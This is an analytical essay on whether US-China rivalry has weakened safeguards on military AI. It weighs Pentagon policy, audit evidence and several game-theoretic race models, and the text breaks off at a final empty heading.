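# Has rivalry between the United States and China led both to take greater risks with military AI?

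## What would count as a race to the bottom in military AI?

The United States and China are each other's main military competitor, and the armed forces of both countries use artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2010s, many analysts have described an AI arms race between them. A narrower worry, often raised alongside this description, is a race to the bottom, in which each country fields military AI with fewer tests, looser rules and less human checking than it would accept without such a rival, because it is afraid of falling behind.

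The United States and China are in a race to the bottom in military AI only if safeguards have become weaker in both countries and their rivalry has helped to weaken them. Safeguards are the rules, tests, reviews and human checks that limit how armed forces field and use AI. Much of the evidence that people offer for such a race, such as empty safety posts at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) or a parade of new drones in Beijing, does not establish that both conditions are met.

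### Military AI, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Military AI is machine-learning and other AI software that armed forces use, and some of it has little to do with weapons. For example, ExecutiveGov, in *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, describes Spectrum Strike, a Pentagon project that automates the approvals units need to use a radio frequency.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to accept or reject. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, began as one. Machine learning picked out people and objects in drone video, and human analysts decided what to do about them.

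An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Autonomous weapons predate the current AI boom. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, which arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

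The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on policy as well as engineering. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must decide whether it strikes. Just Security therefore describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one, meaning that it attacks only what a person has chosen. The safeguard is an operating procedure and a feature of the software. A military could remove it without building anything new, and outside observers would see no change in the drone.

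### Malfunction, unlawful harm and unintended escalation

People who warn that rivalry makes military AI "riskier" may have any of three dangers in mind.

One risk is malfunction, when a system does not do what its designers and operators intended. The Pentagon's definition of failure in Directive 3000.09 includes enemy jamming, decoys and human error as well as faulty code. Machine learning failures are hard to find in advance. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites a 2017 finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, that the usual methods of checking software might not work on deep neural networks at all.

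Unlawful harm is force that breaches the law of war, such as an attack on civilians. It can occur even when an AI system works as intended. For example, a targeting aid may produce the kind of list its designers wanted, but a commander who approves each entry in a few seconds may still kill people whom the law protects.

Unintended escalation is a crisis or war that grows beyond what either government wanted. It can happen even when every machine works as designed. Scharre compares the danger to "flash crashes" in financial markets, where high-speed trading programs contribute to sudden swings in prices. Regulators use circuit breakers to halt trading, but no authority can halt two armies whose automated forces are reacting to each other faster than political leaders can follow.

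Different safeguards address these dangers. Testing catches malfunctions, while legal review and human approval are the main protection against unlawful harm. Limits on how long and over what area a weapon may search for targets can reduce the chance of escalation, though an understanding between the two governments might do more. The dangers also affect different people. An army that fields a faulty weapon may lose soldiers and the battle, which gives it a selfish reason to test. Civilians suffer much of the unlawful harm, and an unintended war would hurt both countries and probably others.

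*International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft paper, cites a long literature in which competition leads to greater risk-taking when outsiders bear part of the harm. If the same holds for armies, competition should weaken safeguards against unlawful harm and escalation before it weakens reliability. Evidence that American or Chinese weapons work well would then leave much of the concern about rivalry unresolved.

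### Risk-taking and risk tolerance

Armed forces accept considerable danger even without pressure from a rival. More than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the forces, and Scharre describes this as business as usual. Directive 3000.09 likewise allows for some risk. Under it, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, rather than reducing the risk as far as possible.

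A military's risk tolerance is the level of risk it would accept even without pressure from a rival. In a race to the bottom, risk-taking means accepting a higher chance of malfunction, unlawful harm or unintended escalation in return for speed or advantage. Evidence of a race therefore has to show that the level of risk a military accepts has risen. A dangerous weapon is weak evidence of this, and so is a difference between two countries. The Soviet and Russian submarine force, for example, has had a far higher accident rate than the American one, but that may reflect poorer risk management rather than a response to the United States.

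A military may cut corners for reasons that have nothing to do with a foreign competitor. The V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 servicemembers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Scharre uses the case to show that militaries press ahead with capabilities they value. But the United States had no rival to beat in tiltrotor aircraft, and the programme manager said the pressure came from a funding deadline.

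### Arms race, security dilemma, race to the bottom

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side's effort responds to the other's. Some scholars define it more narrowly, including the political scientist Michael Wallace, whose 1979 definition Scharre adopts. Wallace applied the term only to rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of each other, by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. Scharre found no AI arms race by that standard in 2021, since an outside estimate put American military research on AI at about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the defence budget. That figure is too old to settle whether there is an arms race in 2026, and spending is a poor guide to safety.

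Two countries can spend more, build more and watch each other closely while their inspectors apply the same standards as before. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, but such a race does not require either navy to launch ships with untested boilers. Rivals may even compete on reliability, because commanders want weapons that work under attack. A recent American example of a build-up is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn of 2026. Project leaders have since set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Whether the command weakens any safeguard depends on how it tests and uses what it buys.

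Safeguards can also slip in a slow programme, so slow adoption does not prove careful testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's head of acquisition later called malpractice.

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps for its own safety, which make another feel less safe and respond. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, described a version of this in 2016 when he asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. The dilemma explains why a state would respond to a rival that may only want to be safe, but not how it would respond. A government under this pressure could automate more, harden its communications, disperse its forces or buy more of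 the weapons it already trusts.

In a race to the bottom, each side lowers its safeguards in response to the other, though both would prefer that neither did.

### Four tests

That definition breaks down into four conditions, and the claim about the United States and China needs all of them.

1. Safeguards have fallen in the United States.
2. Safeguards have fallen in China.
3. The rival's conduct is among the causes.
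4. Both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual haste.

If safeguards have fallen in only one country, that country is taking more risk, but there is no race to the bottom. Rivalry must also have helped cause the decline in both countries, meaning that each would have had stronger safeguards if the other had behaved differently. Rivalry does not have to be the only cause, or even the largest. Changes that both countries would have made anyway, to save money or to copy what worked in Ukraine, do not count.

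A race to the bottom also requires that both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a hurried contest. If one government expected to gain from haste because it was better at hurrying, it would choose haste even if the other side could reliably promise restraint. That would be ordinary competition, even if it caused casualties, and an agreement to slow down would offer that government little. If both governments would rather hold back, the obstacle is that neither can count on the other to do so. Katzke (2025) describes a possible race to build superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" of this sort and concludes that cooperation is achievable. Whether the comparison applies to weapons depends on what the two governments want, which they have reasons to hide.

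### What an observer could look for

Changes in written rules are the most visible sign of weaker safeguards, but they are easy to misread. In a memo signed on September 28, 2026, Hegseth ordered faster approval of defences against drones. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and one service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Removing a duplicate review may not weaken protection. The instruction to weigh delay is stronger evidence of weaker safeguards, because it gives commanders a general reason not to wait. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon said the memo does not change the rules on operational use.

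Staffing shows whether anyone is there to apply the rules. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had been authorized since 2023 to hire 10 people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which draws on a GAO report from that October. GAO also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which is a warning sign. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is harder to interpret because a careful team would be expected to find risks. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and showing a decline would require the same measure from an earlier year.

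A rise in waivers under Directive 3000.09 would be a clearer sign, because it would show that safeguards were weakening even while the text of the rule stayed the same. The directive normally requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

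The time from prototype to fielding matters most for new kinds of system. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in 2018 that the riskiest period comes just after AI enables a new capability, before its users have learned how it goes wrong. Still, a shorter interval may only mean that a system spent less time waiting as it passed between offices. The gap between tests planned and tests run, as in the Osprey programme, is better evidence, though auditors needed access to the records to find it. Accidents are the weakest evidence of a trend because they are rare and often secret, and a military that tests harder may record more of them.

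Evidence about causes and preferences has to come mostly from what officials write, say and agree to. Dates help, because a rule that a government relaxed before its rival did anything new is hard to blame on the rival. Internal documents that name the rival as the reason also help, as do comparisons with countries that face no such competitor. Public speeches are weaker evidence. In January 2026 Hegseth predicted that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to the United States than "imperfect alignment", as KJZZ reports. He was openly arguing for accepting risk in a race, but a speech about a race may be meant to win money or hurry a bureaucracy, and this one doesn't show what he would choose if China slowed down too.

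Positions in negotiations have the same weakness. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A government may resist a treaty because it wants to avoid restrictions, or because it wants restraint but doubts that others would comply.

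### Why China is harder to judge

Nearly all of these signs depend on records that the United States publishes or that its auditors and journalists obtain. China has published no known counterpart to Directive 3000.09 and no independent audit of AI projects in its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Outsiders rely on procurement notices, military journals, parades and official statements. These can show what the PLA wants to buy and what its officers worry about, but seldom how many tests a system passed, who could waive tests, or what happened when the system failed.

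American statements about Chinese practice do not show that rivalry has led China to take greater risks. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, judged in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. Scharre quotes that judgment and calls it undoubtedly true that both countries care less about ethics, safety and international law, but he offers no evidence at that point. They may be right. But the commission was making a forecast, and even if it was correct, the difference in testing could reflect a long-standing difference in risk tolerance rather than an effect of rivalry.

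When one country discloses more than the other, comparisons between them can be distorted in either direction. The country that publishes its failures may look worse than the one that hides them, or observers who distrust secrecy may assume the worst about the country that discloses less. American planners could also wrongly assume that the PLA has cut its testing. If they cut their own in response, the United States will have weakened its safeguards out of fear of China, even though China had not weakened its own.

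## When do arms-race models predict that rivals will cut safety?

American planners who suspect the PLA of skipping tests may still run their own if they think a faulty weapon is more dangerous than a late one. Formal models of arms races predict when a government in this position is likely to rush anyway, based on factors such as how much each side fears losing and how far ahead one side is. The models cannot show that the United States or China has weakened its safeguards.

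### Richardson's model of arms build-ups

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of arms races reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death. It consists of two equations:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and α and β measure how much the fatigue and expense of its own arms restrain it. The terms g and h represent each country's grievances against the other, and are negative for a country that is content.

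Arms levels stop changing when both equations equal zero. That balance is stable if αβ > kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. Suppose two identical countries start with no arms, and each has a grievance of 10, a fatigue of 2 and a reaction of 1. The balance is stable because 2 × 2 is greater than 1 × 1, and each country's arms level off at 10 units. If fatigue is instead 1 and reaction is 2, each country has about 17 units after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three, and nothing in the equations stops the growth.

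A build-up can also begin between two countries that have no quarrel. If the reaction stays at 2 and the fatigue at 1, but both grievances are −10, the balance is 10 units each and is unstable. The countries disarm if both start with 9 units, but arm without limit if both start with 11. This is the security dilemma in mathematical form. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* recounts that Richardson himself concluded that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness.

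Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. When he plotted the increases against the totals, the points lay close to a rising straight line, as the model predicts when reaction outweighs fatigue, but he had only four points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that budgets could also grow together because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries were responding to a third country. He also reports that most surveys of later research find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. The model fit India and Pakistan better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the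 time both went nuclear. So even when two countries' arms grow together, it is hard to tell whether either is reacting to the other.

The model also does not represent decisions about safety. Its variables can stand for budgets, warships or even the accuracy of missiles, but no country in it chooses between deploying a weapon now and finishing its tests first. Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A model of safeguards has to include governments that consider at least the harm an accident would do them.

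### A two-player game with an accident cost

According to Smith, the other influential way to model an arms race is as a two-player game, usually the prisoner's dilemma. The example below adds safety to a small game of this type. Its numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for the United States and China.

Two governments decide at the same time whether to hold back or to rush a system into use with weaker safeguards. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one rushes, it gains an advantage, B, and its rival suffers a loss, L. If both rush, their advantages cancel out. Any government that rushes also faces expected harm from accidents, A, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm that government itself would suffer. The table shows one government's score for three values of A when B is 3 and L is 4.

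| Outcome | A = 2 | A = 3.5 | A = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It rushes alone | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| It holds back alone | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Both rush | −2 | −3.5 | −5 |

When A is 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing scores 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −2 instead of −4 if the rival rushes. Each government therefore rushes whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with −2 when they could have had 0. A promise to hold back would not help much, since each would gain by breaking it.

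When A is 3.5, the game is a stag hunt. Neither government wants to rush alone, because that yields −0.5 while mutual restraint yields 0, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual haste can both last, and which one results depends on trust. A government should rush if it thinks the chance that its rival will rush is above 50 percent. If A falls to 3.2, that threshold drops to 20 percent. The "trust dilemma" that Katzke sees in a race to superintelligence has this structure, so credible reassurance could persuade both sides to hold back.

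When A is 5, neither government races, because holding back is better whatever the rival does. A government that saw its rival rushing would still hold back and leave the rival to suffer the accidents.

More generally, both governments rush if A is smaller than both B and L, and neither does if A is larger than both. The game is a stag hunt if A lies between them and L is larger than B. If A lies between them but B is larger, as when B is 4, L is 3 and A is 3.5, each government wants to rush only if the other holds back. Game theorists call this chicken, and one country may then weaken its safeguards while the other keeps them.

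A includes only the expected accident harm that falls on the government making the choice. Suppose a hasty deployment has an expected harm of 5, of which 3 falls on foreign civilians. A government that bore all the harm would hold back. With the same weapon and the same rivalry, a government that ignores the civilians has an A of 2 and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The game has only two levels of safety, and its players are equals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman drop both restrictions in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model is about teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but they say it can apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

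Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and deploys its system, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, ranging from 0, where it values the rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

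Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads the other in capability by Δ. The leader's choice follows in four steps.

1. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the laggard can expect (1 − e)s.
2. To win instead, the laggard has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It can then expect about s − Δ.
3. Overtaking is not worth it as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
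4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, as in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a broader model and adds that the laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. Given the laggard's choice, the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

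A lead of 0.2 gives the following results.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, but the chance of disaster quadruples as enmity, or how much each team minds losing to the other, increases. With this lead, the leading team would take every precaution if enmity were 0.2 or less. With no lead, a team would take no precautions at any level of enmity above zero.

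These percentages depend on the rule that giving up all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so they are not forecasts for any real technology. If capabilities vary widely compared with that bonus, leads tend to be large and teams seldom gain by cutting corners. If capability hardly matters, teams take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or all capabilities are public. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero in the first case, 33 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third. The risk is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. But the second case can be more dangerous than the third. With an enmity of 0.5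 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when all capabilities are public.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team with no rival would choose complete safety. This assumption makes rivalry the source of all the danger in the model, whereas real armed forces accept accidents for many other reasons too. For the Pentagon and the PLA, the model is therefore better evidence of how risk changes as a rivalry becomes closer or more bitter than of whether rivalry causes the risk.

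### How much a small lead matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck also plays a part. A number called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. For example, a state that is 0.2 ahead in performance has a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20.

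More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When m is close to zero, a state gains almost nothing by cutting safety, so both states choose maximum safety. When m is very large, the slightest gain in performance decides the race, so a state can benefit from cutting safety. Some people expect a race to superintelligence to be like this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the prospect alone of global dominance for whoever gets there first could set off intense competition between the United States and China. A slightly better targeting aid may be worth much less to a state than global dominance.

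Decisiveness also helps explain why information can raise or lower the risk. Two states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find that they are far apart, but may drop their precautions to get ahead if they find that they are almost level. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. They confirm that states are never worse off when neither knows even its own capability, though they concede that real states usually know more.

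The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give offer some support for their model, but one fits better than the other. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a risky development strategy, the kind their model predicts for a state that thinks it is weak and cannot observe its rival's capabilities. But the figures show only that the United States built more missiles. They don't show that it tested them less, so they fit Richardson's model at least as well. The space race is a closer match. President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957.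 An American attempt failed that December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the loser's precautions affect the outcome. In the basic model, only the winner deploys the technology, so only the winner can cause a disaster. But two rival militaries would both field their systems, and either could have an accident. In that case both states take fewer precautions, because neither can secure a safe result by being careful alone. In the version where neither state knows its capability, with an enmity of 1, making the two equally responsible for the outcome halves the safety they choose, unless they were already at the maximum.

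### When states can wait

In the models described so far, each state chooses only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait and learn. In each period, a state may deploy the most capable version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy nothing. The most capable version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. States gain knowledge at random, so a state that is behind may catch up. A state that learns enough can deploy the technology without risk.

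Predictions about close races change if a laggard can wait before competing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety is lowest when the teams are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this holds only if the rivals are moderately hostile or the laggard is weak. In those cases, the laggard stays out until it catches up, and the danger rises when it does. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning, a gap is more dangerous than a tie, because the laggard fields its best system, which it barely understands. If it had caught up, it could have got the same performance from a version it understood better.

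The leader may then hurry and take risks too, even if it would rather have waited. It can see that the laggard is about to gamble with something that could harm them both, and winning quickly would end the race before that happens. The leader has this incentive only if the disaster would be shared, as an unintended war would be.

If an accident harms only the state that fielded the weapon, the leader loses this reason to hurry, but Stafford and colleagues still find the same pattern of risk from gaps and ties, because the reward for winning is enough to make states risk their own forces. They give the example of the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

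Safety research can make a disaster more likely in this model. In one worked case, the enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states use the most capable version if it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it. Just above 17 percent, the laggard finds it too dangerous and stays out. An improvement that moved the risk from slightly above that line to slightly below it would bring the laggard back in and raise the overall chance of a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Larger improvements reduce the danger, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already using their riskiest systems and can't switch to riskier ones.

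Where the model allows several stable outcomes, these results describe the least dangerous one, so real governments might end up in a more dangerous one. More enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged, whereas each of the other factors can increase it in some cases and reduce it in others.

### SAFE and UNSAFE developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well, instead of calculating carefully as the other models require. SAFE developers pay for precautions and move at a speed of 1. UNSAFE developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s, but run a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out their winnings. A third group starts out SAFE and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

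In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything a developer can earn along the way. Two SAFE developers share the prize. Two UNSAFE developers also share it and reach it s times as fast, but they lose their winnings with probability p. Both would therefore do better if both were safe when s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. If UNSAFE developers are 1.5 times as fast, this means a risk of loss above 33 percent.

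But the risk must be well above 33 percent before safe behaviour spreads. An UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize against a SAFE one and half of it against another UNSAFE one. A SAFE developer wins half the prize against another SAFE one and nothing against an UNSAFE one. If the two kinds of opponent are equally common, UNSAFE developers win three times as much, before accounting for speed and setbacks. Safe behaviour therefore takes over only if p > 1 − 1/(3s), where p is the risk and s is the speed. At a speed of 1.5, the risk must be above 78 percent.

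The model predicts a race to the bottom when the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent. At 60 percent, for instance, all the developers would be better off being safe, yet almost all of them end up unsafe. Above 78 percent, setbacks are so likely that unsafe development dies out. Below 33 percent, developers also cut safety, but this is not a race to the bottom because they gain from it on average, leaving aside any losses to bystanders.

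Safe behaviour and the copying strategy usually win long races, partly because a developer that cuts corners can expect its opponent to do the same for the rest of the race. Developers also care more about what they earn in each round when the prize is remote, and an UNSAFE developer can lose those earnings if it is caught. Han and colleagues even find conditions in which developers are more cautious than is good for them. In short races, adding competitors makes UNSAFE behaviour more likely, because one UNSAFE developer is enough to beat a whole group of safe ones.

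### Where the models agree and disagree

Richardson's equations cannot predict a fall in safety, but the other models broadly agree to expect one only when two conditions hold. Weaker safeguards must really improve the chance of winning, and losing must be bad enough to outweigh the accidents that the decision-maker expects to suffer. Bitter enemies have no reason to skip tests if the time saved would not change who wins, and a decisive technology does not make states reckless if they hardly mind who gets it first. Unless both conditions hold, we can infer little about safety from a rival's arrival or a rise in its spending.

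The models make different predictions about which rivals will cut safety and when. Suppose that China is slightly behind the United States in some autonomous weapon and then draws level. Armstrong and colleagues would expect both countries to take fewer precautions. Stafford and colleagues would expect the same if hostility were moderate, but more care if the two were very hostile and China had already been able to compete with inferior systems. So a report that the gap has closed is evidence of falling safeguards only when combined with evidence of how hostile the two governments are and what the lagging country could do with the technology it had.

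The models also disagree about whether both countries will cut their safeguards. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader and the laggard both take risks, but the laggard takes more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard can take risks while the leader fields a safer version of the technology. In a game of chicken, one side keeps its safeguards because the other has dropped them. Reckless behaviour by one country is therefore not evidence that the other is reckless too.

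Chinese secrecy could raise or lower the risk. If small leads in military AI are decisive and the two countries are close, American planners may be more careful when they don't know how close. If small leads matter less, openness is safer in the models, because planners who cannot see that China is well behind may cut safeguards unnecessarily to stay ahead.

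## How well do these models fit autonomous weapons?

Most of the models that predict a fall in safety describe a race that ends when one competitor builds the technology, leaving everyone else to bear the consequences. Autonomous weapons have not developed that way. By 2015 at least 30 countries had fielded air and missile defences with modes that attack incoming threats automatically while a person supervises, according to Defense One (2015). Israel's early start with the Harpy, a loitering munition, did not end the competition to build drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries.

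Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that a small technical lead matters much between the United States and China either. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he supposed that the leading American AI laboratories were six to 12 months ahead of the Chinese ones. But he roughly estimated that the American military is five to 10 years behind the frontier in adopting AI, in which case the laboratories' lead would give it no advantage on the battlefield. He thinks that working out how to use a weapon matters more than getting it first. His view corresponds to low decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which means that neither country gains much by skipping a few months of tests.

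A war would set a deadline, because a weapon that arrives after the fighting is useless. Nobody knows when or whether such a war will come, so the deadline depends on what each government believes. A government that expects to fight within two years has much the same reason to hurry as a competitor near the end of a race, while one that expects decades of armed peace has time to fix faults as it finds them. Han and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this, since safe developers usually win long races but often lose short ones.

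### Who pays when a weapon fails

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster harms every team equally. This assumption fits an unintended war reasonably well, but it fits most malfunctions poorly. If a swarm of American drones loses its way and crashes into the sea, the United States loses the drones and China benefits. The model therefore leaves out an extra reason for a military to test its weapons, which is that their failures help its enemy.

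A failure may kill people from either side or from neither. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner while using Aegis, a highly automated air-defence system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the shootdown partly to how Aegis displayed information to its operators. The harm fell on the civilians aboard the airliner rather than on the navy that had bought the system.

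Autonomous weapons may also reduce harm to their own users. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that has the machines, and therefore makes war less politically damaging for that side. They discuss decisions to go to war, but the point applies to testing too. If the V-22 tiltrotor had flown its tests with nobody on board, the losses from its crashes might have been mainly financial. If the government's own expected losses fall and nothing else changes, the simple game in the previous section becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma.

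### What rivals can see

An intelligence agency can count aircraft and tanks, but Scharre told Rodriguez that nobody has a comparable way to tell whose swarming algorithm is better, short of fighting. Safety is even harder to observe. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what their targeting software can do and whether anyone has used its autonomous modes in combat. So even if both governments wanted restraint, as in a stag hunt, neither could easily confirm that the other was running its safety tests.

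Ignorance reduces the danger in some of the models, but that result assumes that people who do not know how good a system is will judge it without bias. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also directed a Pentagon office for policy on emerging capabilities, expects them to overrate it at first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he describes an early "hype period" in which this overconfidence leads users to look less carefully for errors. An army could then field a weapon too soon without realising that it was taking a risk. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the technology works better than users think.

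### Scharre's case against the arms-race label

Even when rivals cannot see each other's test results, they can hear each other's speeches, many of which describe a race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that this description is wrong. He accepts that the United States and China arguably meet some of Wallace's conditions for an arms race, since their capabilities are roughly comparable and each makes policy with the other in mind. But they do not meet the condition of abnormally fast growth in military budgets, since AI research took up less than 1 percent of the American defence budget in 2020. Scharre adds that AI is not a weapon, and compares it to electricity, which has many military and civilian uses.

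In 2025 he still thought the United States was clearly not in an AI arms race. He put AI's share of the defence budget at about 1 percent and told Rodriguez that this was "not even a priority". But that figure came from a Bloomberg count that was already a couple of years old.

Spending has probably grown since then. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028, growing about 33 percent a year after 2023. This estimate must count different things from Scharre's, because its world total for 2022 is lower than his American total for 2020.

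Wallace's test could also miss a real race in AI, because software may cost too little to show up in national accounts the way battleships did. If AI takes up 1 percent of a defence budget, doubling that spending in a year adds only 1 percent to the total.

Scharre considers the competition risky because officials who believe they are in a race may shorten testing to field a system before their rival does, even if the belief is false. He therefore advises governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race. He thinks American officials sometimes emphasize speed too much, and gives the example of Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, who wrote in 2020 that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it".

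This part of the argument is still conjecture for military AI. Scharre shows that militaries cut tests under other kinds of pressure, as in the V-22 programme, and suggests that commercial competition may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. He also cites a 2019 assessment by RAND, a research organisation, which found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform safely. If RAND was right, the Pentagon had little safety margin to give up, but the finding does not show that fear of China had reduced it.

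By 2025 Scharre was calling the contest an "adoption competition", in which each military tries to put into use a technology available to both. The effect on safeguards is unclear. Tests take time, so a military that wants AI in its units quickly may see them as an obstacle. But soldiers have to trust a weapon before they will use it properly, and an accident with an untested one could delay adoption. A military that is years behind the frontier may also be able to speed up adoption by cutting paperwork before it has to cut testing.

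### The argument from reliability

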